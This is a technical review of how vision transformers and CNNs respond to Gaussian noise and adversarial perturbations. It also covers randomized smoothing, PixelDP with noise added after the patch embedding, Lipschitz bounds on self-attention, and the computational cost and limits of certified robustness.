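Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to pixel-by-pixel stripes (high frequencies). The discrete cosine transform computes the strength of each pattern. A 224×224 image has 50,176 patterns per colour channel. In photographs, most of the energy (the sum of the squared strengths) lies in the low frequencies, which carry the overall shapes. Representing edges and textures requires the high frequencies.

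Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies. The transform is a rotation of the space of images, and independent Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so the noise at every frequency has standard deviation σ. The lowest 32×32 frequencies are 1,024 of the 50,176, so they hold about 2% of the noise energy. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a norm of 97 in total but only 14 in these frequencies. A network that used only these frequencies would ignore 98% of the noise energy, but it would also lose the textures that help distinguish dog breeds.

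*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) removed the high frequencies from ImageNet images and found that CNNs depend on them more than ViTs do. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a ViT-B performed better than a ResNet on images with only low frequencies and worse on images with only high frequencies.

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, tested random noise one frequency band at a time. They transformed random noise δ into frequencies, kept a narrow band with a mask M, transformed it back and added it to the image:

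x_noise = x + F⁻¹(F(δ) ⊙ M)

The most direct support for the frequency argument is that high-frequency noise hurt the ResNet, while low-frequency noise hurt the ViT. Both networks were trained from scratch with the same heavy augmentation, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the result.

### Filtered attacks

Shao and colleagues ran a similar test with adversarial perturbations. A 40-step attack first searched for a harmful perturbation in which no value changed by more than a set attack radius. A filter then kept only part of it, either the lowest 32×32 frequencies or the highest 192×192. The table gives the accuracy that remained on ImageNet:

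| Network | Low frequencies, radius 0.001 | Low, 0.01 | High frequencies, radius 0.001 | High, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 83.1% | 79.0% | 62.9% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 78.0% | 75.8% | 49.6% | 3.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 80.3% | 76.4% | 53.1% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.0% | 59.0% | 47.7% | 3.3% |

When only low frequencies remain, raising the attack radius lowers the accuracy of both the ViT-B and the ResNet-50 by about 16 points. When only high frequencies remain, the ViT-B loses half its accuracy and the ResNet-50 loses nearly all of its accuracy. Only comparisons under the same filter are fair, because the high-frequency filter keeps 73% of the patterns and the low-frequency filter keeps 2%.

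These results are for attacks, rather than random noise, on networks trained on clean images. A network with a linear score, w·x, shows how the two are related. An attack that changes each input value by at most r can move the score by up to r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Gaussian noise moves it randomly, with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If the weights are spread evenly over all 150,528 values, ‖w‖₁ is 388 times ‖w‖₂. An attack of size 0.001 can then move the score by 0.39‖w‖₂, which is more than the 0.25‖w‖₂ typical of noise at σ = 0.25. Small weights on high frequencies therefore protect against both attacks and noise. But real networks are far from linear over distances as large as the noise norm, so the attack results are only indirect evidence about smoothing.

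### Self-attention as an averaging filter

The best-known explanation for the difference is that self-attention averages. Write a_i1, a_i2, … for the attention weights of patch i, which are positive and sum to one. Suppose the values they average share the same signal and carry independent noise of variance τ². With fixed weights, the noise variance of the output is

τ² Σ_j a_ij²

Attention takes a weighted average over patches, which reduces noise. With equal weights over 196 patches, the noise variance falls by a factor of 196. If half the weight is on the patch itself and the rest is spread evenly, the variance falls by a factor of about four. A convolutional filter can average too, but it can also have negative weights, which let it measure differences between neighbouring pixels and make it respond strongly to noise. Park and Kim call attention layers low-pass filters and convolutions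 high-pass filters for this reason.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a version of the claim. They split a feature's values across the patches, z, into their mean, DC[z], and everything else, HC[z]. An attention matrix A leaves a constant list unchanged, because each of its rows sums to one. All its entries are positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem every other eigenvalue is smaller than one in size. Applying A repeatedly therefore removes everything but a constant:

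‖HC[Aᵗz]‖ / ‖DC[Aᵗz]‖ → 0 as t grows

However, the proof covers only the attention matrix, and a transformer block also has a skip connection, which adds the input back. Wang and colleagues show that with this connection, their bound no longer guarantees that the differences between patches shrink, though they argue that the mean still comes to dominate with depth.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) argue in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* that smoothing is not inevitable. In a simplified layer with fixed weights, each component of the features is multiplied by 1 + λ_H λ_A, where λ_A is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix, equal to 1 for the mean, and λ_H is an eigenvalue of the value and projection weights. If λ_H is 0.5, the mean grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer and a component with λ_A = 0.1 grows by only 1.05, so the patches become more alike. If λ_H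 is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.95, so the mean shrinks faster than the differences between patches. In measurements of trained models, features became more alike with depth in the ViT and DeiT models trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a small ViT trained on CIFAR data.

Park and Kim's measurements are also mixed. Attention layers nearly always weakened the high frequencies in a ViT's features, while the two-layer networks between them strengthened these frequencies. But in the earliest blocks, where the noise enters, attention strengthened them too.

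The theory also does not directly describe pixel noise, because "high frequency" in the proof means any difference between patches, on a grid of only 14×14. Most of the fine detail in an image lies within patches, and the patch embedding turns it into features before attention averages across patches. This averaging can still reduce the noise in those features, but the theorem does not imply that a ViT is insensitive to fine stripes or grain.

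### The first layers

The patch embedding does not have to remove any noise. In ViT-B, it is a linear map W from the 768 values of a patch to 768 features. If W is invertible, the later layers could recover the noisy patch exactly. In DeiT-S, which has 384 features per patch, the map must discard at least half the dimensions. This helps against noise only if the trained map discards directions that hold more noise than signal.

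*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) argues that larger patches suppress more noise. It proves that a smooth k×k filter passes on at most C/k² of the noise energy, where C is a constant. For an averaging filter, the share is 1/k², or 1/256 for a 16×16 patch. But the proof covers only filters that blur, and the 768 filters that a ViT-B applies to each patch cannot all average it without losing image detail.

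To test the prediction, they added Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and ranked 1,174 public models by accuracy before and after. Each image's noise level was between 0.2 and 0.44. Models with larger patches climbed further in the ranking, which they read as greater robustness. The accuracies do not support that reading. These three ViT-B models share a training recipe and were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k:

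| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Loss (points) | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 27 |
| 16×16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 65 |
| 32×32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 327 |

The model with the largest patches loses the most accuracy and is the least accurate under noise. It climbs the most places in the ranking partly because it starts much lower. The evidence that larger filters improve robustness to noise is stronger for CNNs. When Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five small datasets, those with larger first-layer filters were more accurate under noise.

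The layers before the transformer blocks can affect robustness more than the blocks themselves. The ViT-B with a ResNet front end has the same 12 transformer blocks as the plain ViT-B, but under Shao and colleagues' stronger high-frequency filtered attack, its accuracy is 7.3%, compared with 33.4% for the plain ViT-B. T2T-ViT-14, which has a patch-merging front end, does no better than the ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues suggest that these front ends learn edges and lines, which raise clean accuracy but are easy to disturb. The networks were trained separately, so part of the gap could come from differences in training.

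Attention alone does not guarantee robustness. Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, kept 7.9% accuracy under a strong unfiltered attack of radius 0.001, compared with 13.2% for the ResNet-50 and 39.8% for the plain ViT-B.

The ResNet-50 has a clear weakness under noise in its max pooling step, which follows the first filters and keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window. If the true values are all equal and the noise on them is independent with standard deviation τ, the largest of nine noisy values is too high by 1.49τ on average. Its mean squared error is 2.56τ², compared with 0.11τ² for the average of the nine. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on clean images with max pooling and with average pooling. Average pooling raised test accuracy under noise on all five datasets, from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds. A plain ViT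 has no such pooling step, so some of its advantage over a standard ResNet may not come from attention.

### Normalization

Noise also changes the statistics that normalization layers depend on. Suppose a feature has variance v on clean images and noise adds variance s. Batch normalization divides by the stored √v, and layer normalization divides by roughly √(v + s). If s equals v, the batch-normalized feature has 1.41 times its usual standard deviation. The layer-normalized feature keeps its usual standard deviation, but its signal shrinks to 0.71 of its normal size. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same in both cases, so layer normalization removes no noise and can help only by keeping features in the range that later layers were trained on.

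An additional layer normalization right after the patch embedding seems to make ViTs more robust to noise. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) proposed this change, and Kim and colleagues later tested a similar one by training a ViT on ImageNet with and without the extra layer. The layer raised top-5 accuracy from 69.0% to 76.1% under noise and from 93.8% to 94.1% on clean images.

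Layer normalization does not explain the frequency results, though. ConvNeXt uses it too, and its accuracy under the stronger high-frequency attack is only 6.8%. Any disadvantage from stored statistics should also disappear once a CNN trains on noisy images.

Before any of these layers, the software rescales the pixel values, which can affect comparisons between public models. Many ViTs divide by 0.5, while CLIP's ViTs divide by about 0.27, which nearly doubles both the noise that reaches the first layer and the contrast of the image. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model on photographs of pets, switching to 0.5 raised its accuracy under noise from 54.0% to 75.6%. The same switch added only one percentage point for a ViT trained on labelled ImageNet images.

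### Flat minima

Another proposed explanation is Park and Kim's finding that a ViT's loss is flatter than a ResNet's, meaning that small changes to the weights raise it less. A small change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect as a small change to the image, so a flatter loss might also make a network less sensitive to noise.

Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks such a flat loss, helps against attacks but shows no such benefit under random noise. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a ViT-B trained this way kept 63.4% accuracy under an attack of radius 0.001, compared with 48.9% for an ordinary ViT-B, and a sharpness-aware ViT also had the highest certified accuracy behind a denoiser. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, random noise reduced the sharpness-aware ViT-B's accuracy from 80.2% to 57.1%, while a ViT-B trained on the same images with strong augmentation fell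 from 79.2% to 62.2%. Flatness may therefore help with small perturbations and slightly imperfect denoised images without helping much against strong noise.

### How clean-trained networks score on noisy images

Many studies have measured accuracy on ImageNet-C or similar sets of corrupted images. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the standard deviations of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 is close to the fourth of these five levels, and the other usual smoothing levels, 0.5 and 1.0, are stronger than all of them. Unlike smoothing, ImageNet-C also clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which removes half of the noise energy on a black or white pixel.

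Early comparisons such as *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViTs withstand noise and other corruptions better than CNNs. Later studies that matched the training recipes disagree with one another:

- *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found no difference under adversarial attack once the CNNs had the transformers' recipe. According to a summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the transformer, DeiT-S, still did better than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and the experiments traced this to self-attention.
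- *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) also found a small ViT more robust than a ResNet-50 under the same recipe, but some recent CNNs were more robust than Swin.
- *RobustART* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion, that with aligned training ViTs resist attacks better and natural noise worse.

The conflict may come from the choice of shared training recipe. Heavy augmentation usually helps against natural corruptions, and ViTs depend on it more than CNNs do, so a shared recipe without it would put ViTs at a disadvantage. These studies also combine noise with other corruptions such as blur, and an overall score can obscure the results under Gaussian noise alone.

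Recent measurements of the effect of Gaussian noise alone vary just as widely. In *HOLE* (2025), noise of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 63.0%, but a ViT's only from 96.0% to 91.5%. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, noise with a standard deviation of 30 (about 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale) lowered a ConvNeXt's accuracy only from 97.82% to 97.81%. Handwriting is an easier test than photographs because its strokes are large and high-contrast, but the result shows that a convolutional network can be insensitive to moderate noise without using attention.

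Training can change the result as much as architecture does. Kim and colleagues list five supervised ViT-B/16 models that have the same resolution but were trained differently, and their accuracy under noise ranges from 57.1% to 74.5%. For one training recipe, adding pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy by 5.4 points on clean images and 9.0 points under noise.

These figures also cast doubt on the 5.0% that Shao and colleagues reported for a clean-trained ViT-S at σ = 0.25. Kim and colleagues found 59.2% for a ViT-S, with noise that was stronger on average. Differences in training and clipping could explain part of this twelvefold gap, but probably not all of it. Until someone resolves the conflict, the ViT-S's tie with the ResNets in Shao and colleagues' test is weak evidence that clean-trained ViTs have no advantage on raw noisy images.

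### After training on noise

There are good reasons to expect the two architectures to become more alike once they train on noise. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, work out what weak Gaussian noise does to the training loss L:

E[L(x + ε)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Tr(H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The first-order term drops out because the noise averages to zero. Training on noise therefore penalizes a loss that curves sharply as the pixels change, in any architecture. A network that starts with more curvature has more to correct. The approximation breaks down for strong noise, but signal processing gives a similar prediction there. The best linear estimate of a clean pattern's strength multiplies the noisy strength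 by

S / (S + σ²)

where S is the pattern's average energy in clean images. Where the signal is as strong as the noise, the factor is one half. For fine detail with a hundredth of the noise energy, it is about 1%. Noise training thus rewards any network for ignoring most fine detail, and a CNN can do this by learning filters that blur.

The certified results fit this expectation. Fine-tuning on denoised images shrinks the ViT's lead over a Wide-ResNet, and CNNs lead when both kinds of network train from scratch on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Neither result shows how the networks respond to each frequency. Repeating Park and Kim's noise test on a ViT and a CNN that had both trained on noise would show this.

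The two architectures may still benefit from different kinds of noise. Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on clean images, with an epoch of noisy ones at regular intervals. The ViT benefited more from Gaussian noise than from impulse noise, which sets random pixel values to their minimum or maximum, while the ResNet benefited more from impulse noise. They suggest that impulse noise counteracts a CNN's reliance on small neighbourhoods, while Gaussian noise makes a ViT less reliant on misleading large-scale features. Because they compared the two kinds of noise within each architecture, their results do not show which network handles Gaussian noise better after training. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports mostly similar effects from adding noise to the internal features of a CNN and a ViT. In both, more noise lowered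 clean accuracy, and a moderate amount gave the best resistance to attacks.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, ViTs fine-tuned on Gaussian noise became more accurate on noisy images but not on blurred ones. This suggests that learning to ignore fine detail doesn't fully explain the improvement on noisy images. Blurring removes high frequencies, so a network that has learned to do without them should also cope better with blur. The ViTs may have learned to recognize and discount the noise itself. The fine-tuning was on a small scale, though, and longer training could have a broader effect.

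## Can the noise be added inside a vision transformer instead of to its pixels?

Noise can be added inside a vision transformer if the layers before the noise amplify any change to the image by at most a known factor. In practice, this means adding it right after the patch embedding, before any self-attention. The certificates researchers have obtained this way are weaker than those from pixel noise, mostly because the proof behind them is less exact.

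### How PixelDP works

PixelDP, the method that Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, splits a network in two. The first part, g, turns the image into features, and the second part, h, turns the features into a score between 0 and 1 for each label. Random noise Z goes between them:

A(x) = h(g(x) + Z)

The network runs many times with fresh noise and predicts the label with the highest average score.

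Because an attacker changes the pixels while the noise is added to the features, the proof needs a bound on how far a change to the pixels can move the features. This bound is the sensitivity Δ. It equals the Lipschitz constant of g, the part of the network before the noise, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If the noise is added to the pixels, g is the identity and Δ is 1. If g is a linear layer, Δ is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, which is easy to compute.

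The rest of the proof comes from differential privacy. The noisy features are (ε, δ)-private for perturbations of size L if, for any two images x and x′ at most L apart and any set S of possible outcomes,

P(g(x) + Z ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(g(x′) + Z ∈ S) + δ

Gaussian noise with σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ΔL/ε guarantees this for ε up to 1. Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, which gives σ = 2.54ΔL. Anything computed from the noisy features keeps the guarantee, so h can be any network, as long as no skip connection bypasses the noise.

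The average scores obey the same inequality. A perturbation can therefore lower the leading label's average from E_A to (E_A − δ)/e^ε at worst, and raise a rival's from E_B to e^ε E_B + δ. The prediction cannot change if

E_A > e^(2ε) E_B + (1 + e^ε) δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and only one other label, a label with an average score of 92% passes this test, but one with 90% fails.

For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put a small convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, in front of a pre-trained Inception network. They added the noise after the autoencoder's first layer and certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.09.

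Placing the noise deeper saves computation, because g runs once per image and only h runs on every noisy copy. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) built the early layers of a ResNet-18 so that they preserve distances. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then took about 8 seconds instead of 12, but performance fell by about 6% at σ = 0.25 and 1.5% at σ = 1.0.

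But sensitivity is harder to bound deeper in the network, because multiplying the layers' constants gives a looser bound with every added layer. Training also tends to raise the sensitivity, since larger features reduce the noise's relative effect. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early and constraining the layers before it throughout training.

### Why the noise has to come before attention

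Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token (the vector for one patch) is a single number. Token i then attends to token j with a weight proportional to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ), where a depends on the layer's weights. If xᵢ is zero, all the attention weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. A small increase in xᵢ shifts weight toward the larger tokens, and the output changes at the rate

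a·Var(x) + 1/n

where n is the number of tokens. With a = 1 and three tokens, 0, s and −s, the rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It has no upper limit, because the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which keeps a given network's tokens bounded, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on these inputs. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that on bounded inputs this constant grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews several bounds for attention and notes that they also grow with the size of the input. A certificate would also have to cover the layer normalization before attention, which divides by a token's standard deviation and can greatly amplify changes to a nearly uniform token. The noise would have to grow in proportion to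 the combined bound.

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues adapted PixelDP to vision transformers and tested it without a bound on the network's sensitivity. They added noise after the first attention block of a ViT trained on SVHN, and accuracy stayed close to the noise-free 97.0% at every noise level. This is probably because training could enlarge the features until the noise hardly mattered. Without the bound, the high accuracy under noise does not certify any robustness.

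### Noise after the patch embedding

The patch embedding is linear, so training can hold its sensitivity at 1 by rescaling the weights after every step. Yan and colleagues did this for the patch embedding of a ViT-Tiny and the first convolution of a ResNet-50. They tried both Gaussian noise and Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. In PixelDP, Laplace noise protects against perturbations measured by the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), so it uses a sensitivity bound in that norm.

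The table gives accuracy on single noisy CIFAR-10 images. The attack size L sets the standard deviation of the noise, which is 2.54L for Gaussian noise and 1.41L for Laplace noise.

| Network | Noise | Constraint | L = 0.03 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 | L = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | Spectral | 91.6% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Laplace | Inherited ℓ1 bound | 85.3% | 79.2% | 65.3% | 49.4% |
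| ViT-Tiny | Gaussian | Spectral | 84.8% | 70.2% | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Laplace | Inherited ℓ1 bound | 28.9% | 18.5% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | Laplace | Spectral | 85.5% | 80.3% | 54.7% | 31.3% |

The ViT's accuracy falls gradually as Gaussian noise increases, but with Laplace noise and the bound inherited from PixelDP, it is only 28.9% at the lowest noise level and falls to chance at the highest. On SVHN, the ViT's accuracy with this Laplace setup equals the share of the most common digit at every noise level. The Laplace noise itself can't be the cause, because it is weaker than the Gaussian noise at the same L, and the ViT trains well with it under a spectral constraint.

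The cause is how much each constraint shrinks the weights. The inherited bound adds up the absolute values of all the weights that act on one colour channel, across every filter and every position within the filter. Training divides the weights by this sum, which is much larger than the spectral norm. For random initial weights, Yan and colleagues derive the approximate ratio of the two:

ρ ≈ C√(2/π) / (√M + √N)

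Here M is the number of filters, C = Mk² is the number of weights per colour channel for k×k filters, and N = 3k² is the number of pixel values that each filter covers. The prediction is close to the measured ratio for all three first layers they examined:

| First layer | Weights per channel, C | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 filters of 3×3 | 144 | 12.5 | 13 |
| ResNet-50, 64 filters of 3×3 | 576 | 34.8 | 38 |
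| ViT-Tiny, 192 filters of 4×4 | 3,072 | 118 | 123 |

With the same noise, the ViT's initial signal is therefore 123 times weaker under the inherited bound than under the spectral constraint. This ratio drops to about 55 within 20 epochs of training and stays there. At L = 0.03, Yan and colleagues put the signal at 2.4 times the noise under the spectral constraint and at about 4% of the noise under the inherited bound.

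Part of this loss is unnecessary even for ℓ1 attacks. The inherited bound is designed for an ordinary convolution, whose overlapping filters apply all their weights to each pixel. A ViT's patches do not overlap, so each filter applies the weights from only one of its 4×4 positions to a given pixel. With the exact ℓ1 bound for this case, accuracy at L = 0.03 rises from 28.9% to 70.8%. The spectral constraint raises it to 85.5%.

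On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues tested two classifiers behind Lecuyer and colleagues' autoencoder design. With Gaussian noise at L = 1.0, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 50.9% for the convolutional Inception network and from 81.1% to 51.8% for a ViT-Base. The two also lost similar amounts at lower noise levels, so self-attention showed no advantage when both networks received images from the same noisy convolutional front end.

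### Why noise on the pixels certifies more

The spectral constraint restores accuracy but invalidates the original Laplace certificate, whose proof requires an ℓ1 bound. Converting a Euclidean bound into an ℓ1 bound multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of features. The ViT-Tiny has 12,288 features, so the noise would have to be 111 times stronger.

Yan and colleagues avoid this factor with a bound on the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome is for one image than for the other. For Laplace noise, this loss is a sum of independent terms, one per feature. If the perturbation moves feature i by vᵢ, its term lies between −|vᵢ|/b and |vᵢ|/b, where b is the scale of the noise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum can stray from its mean, and the limit depends only on the sum of the vᵢ². A perturbation of Euclidean size r therefore satisfies the privacy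 condition with

ε = r²/(2b²) + (r/b)√(2 ln(1/δ))

whatever the number of features. For the same ε and δ, Laplace noise still needs 1.47 times the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, so Gaussian noise remains the better choice against Euclidean attacks.

Yan and colleagues compared their pixel-smoothed ViT-Tiny (σ = 0.254) with a repaired Laplace model of the same design, trained for equally long on CIFAR-10 at L = 0.1. The smoothed predictions were almost equally accurate, at 81.1% for Laplace noise and 81.6% for pixel noise, but the certificates differed greatly. The table also shows the share of votes that each certificate requires, calculated from the formulas for a single rival label and without sampling error:

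| Radius | Share required, pixel noise | Certified, pixel noise | Share required, Laplace | Certified, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 53% | 77.6% | 77% | 69.3% |
| 0.03 | 55% | 77.0% | 85% | 64.4% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 75.8% | 95% | 51.7% |

The theorem for pixel noise uses the exact worst case for Gaussian noise. PixelDP instead summarizes the noise by two numbers, ε and δ, which must cover every possible set of outcomes. It then applies the factor e^ε to both the leading label and its rival. Even for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.254, PixelDP requires the leading label to win 77% of the votes at radius 0.05. At radius 0.2 it requires 99%, which 300 votes cannot establish even if they are unanimous. This explains why Yan and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had zero certified accuracy at that radius.

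A differential privacy analysis can avoid this slack. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a full curve that describes how well any statistical test could tell the two noisy images apart. For Gaussian noise, this gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

Zeng and colleagues prove that this radius also holds for Gaussian noise at an inner layer, once the radius is divided by the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. Yan and colleagues' Gaussian ViTs have a sensitivity of 1, so they could use the radius unchanged. With PixelDP, the one trained for 400 epochs at L = 0.1 certifies 74.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, which requires 55% of the votes, but only 57.7% of images at radius 0.05. The exact formula would require 58% of the votes at radius 0.05, so certified accuracy there should be close to 74%.

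Moving Gaussian noise from the pixels to the patch embedding therefore seems to lower the percentage of certified images by only about three points, since pixel noise certifies 77.0% at a required share of 55%. The 70.2% with inner noise and the 81.6% with pixel noise, which are further apart, can't be compared directly because the first figure is for single noisy copies and the second is for the vote.

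In principle, adding the noise inside the network instead of to the pixels can't improve a Euclidean certificate. Applying a linear layer of sensitivity 1 to a noisy image, then adding a little more noise, gives exactly the same distribution as adding noise to the layer's output for the clean image. The noisy features therefore contain no more information about the clean image than the noisy pixels do.

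### Bounding the whole transformer

A certificate needs no noise if one can bound the Lipschitz constant K of the entire network. The prediction is then safe within radius r whenever the top score leads by more than √2·Kr, which a single run can check. In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) start from a pre-trained transformer and base its attention weights on the distance between queries and keys, a form that Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved to have a finite Lipschitz constant. They then shrink each layer's weights while keeping its outputs close to the original ones, and fine-tune the network. For a six-layer ViT on CIFAR-10, this lowered the bound on K from about 8 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1. Even so, only 33.1% of images could be certified for the ViT at radius 0.14, compared with 69.1% for a small CNN treated the same way. On ImageNet, images could be certified for only the two smallest of 14 transformers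 (21.7% and 17.3% of images), and the bound for ViT-B/16 was still 1,720.

Later networks of this kind get better results by dropping attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaces it with an operation that shifts some features to neighbouring positions, and certifies 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images at the same radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a similar shift in a network with two billion parameters. It certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 but only 22.4% at radius 1.0, where the smoothed DMAE ViT-L certifies 64.6%.

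## What does certification cost, and what does the guarantee leave out?

Certifying one ImageNet image with a plain ViT-B/16 takes about two minutes on a data-centre GPU, and a large denoiser raises that to an hour or more. The certificate guarantees that no small Euclidean perturbation can change the label. It does not show that the label is right, and it gives little protection against changes spread over every pixel.

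### Samples times the time of one pass

The cost of a certificate is the number of noisy copies multiplied by the time the base classifier needs for one. The table works this out from published timings:

| Base classifier | GPU | One copy | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1.1 ms | 11 s | 110 s |
| ViT-B/16 | A100 | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 124 s |
| Diffusion + ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | A100 | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 121 s |
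| Diffusion + BEiT-L, if 1.5 s is per batch | A100 | 47 ms | 7.8 min | 1.3 hours |
| Diffusion + BEiT-L, if 1.5 s is per image | A100 | 1.5 s | 4.2 hours | 42 hours |

*RRISE* gives 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images. That figure is the 2019 timing in the ResNet-50 row multiplied by the number of images, so it does not describe a transformer. With the ViT-B/16 timing from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, the total would be about 1,700 GPU-hours on a newer GPU.

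The last two rows differ because the latency in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32, can be read two ways. The paper's ImageNet experiment (1,000 images, 10,000 copies each, three noise levels) would have taken 12,500 GPU-hours at 1.5 seconds per copy, or about 390 at 1.5 seconds per batch. The per-batch reading is more plausible because latency usually means the wait for a whole batch, and the per-copy reading would make one copy take 1,200 times as long as in a ViT-B/16, for a pipeline with ten times the parameters.

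Adding GPUs makes certification faster but doesn't reduce the total GPU time it requires. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the noisy copies of an image are independent, so any number of GPUs can process them in parallel, and each GPU needs only enough memory to hold the model. A hundred A100s would certify an image with a ViT-B/16 in just over a second.

Using fewer copies where the vote is clear also reduces computation. *RRISE* tested a rule that chooses the number of copies for each image from a small pilot vote, using a ViT-Tiny on Tiny ImageNet (64×64 images in 200 classes). With a cap of 10,000 copies, the rule used an average of 5,548 in its strict setting and 2,355 in its loose one. Certified accuracy at radius 0, the least demanding test, stayed at 28.0%.

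### Predicting is much cheaper than certifying

To predict, the smoothed classifier only has to determine which label gets the most votes. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues counts the votes for the top two labels and returns the one with more votes if a fair coin would rarely produce such an uneven split. Otherwise it abstains. For an error probability of 0.001, 11 unanimous votes are enough, while a 60–40 split needs about 270 votes. Collecting these votes with a ViT-B/16 takes between 14 milliseconds and a third of a second.

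A deployed system can therefore answer using a few hundred noisy copies at most and run certification only on a test set. Its answers are still robust. If an image's true radius is larger than the perturbation, the procedure returns the same label as before or abstains, except with the chosen error probability. But the user doesn't learn the radius for that image.

### Replacing the votes with a formula

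Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which researchers introduced in April 2026, tries to avoid the sampling altogether. It runs the network once on the clean image and approximates what noise would do to the class scores. Let φ(x) be the features before the last layer, W the last layer's weights and J the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. For small noise ε, the scores are roughly

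z(x + ε) ≈ W(φ(x) + Jε)

In this approximation, Gaussian noise on the pixels gives Gaussian scores whose covariance the method can calculate. The method adds a term for uncertainty about W, then replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to one. It draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often each label has the highest probability, and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound on that count in the usual radius formula.

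The reported results are striking. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, with a ViT-B/16 that never trained on noise:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 123.5 s |
| Ordinary smoothing, after noise training | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 s |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 s |

But the theorem requires a lower bound on the share of noisy copies to which the base classifier gives the label. The Clopper–Pearson step here instead bounds the share of Dirichlet draws in which the label leads. More draws make the estimate of this second share more precise but don't bring it closer to the first, and the method doesn't prove an inequality between the two shares.

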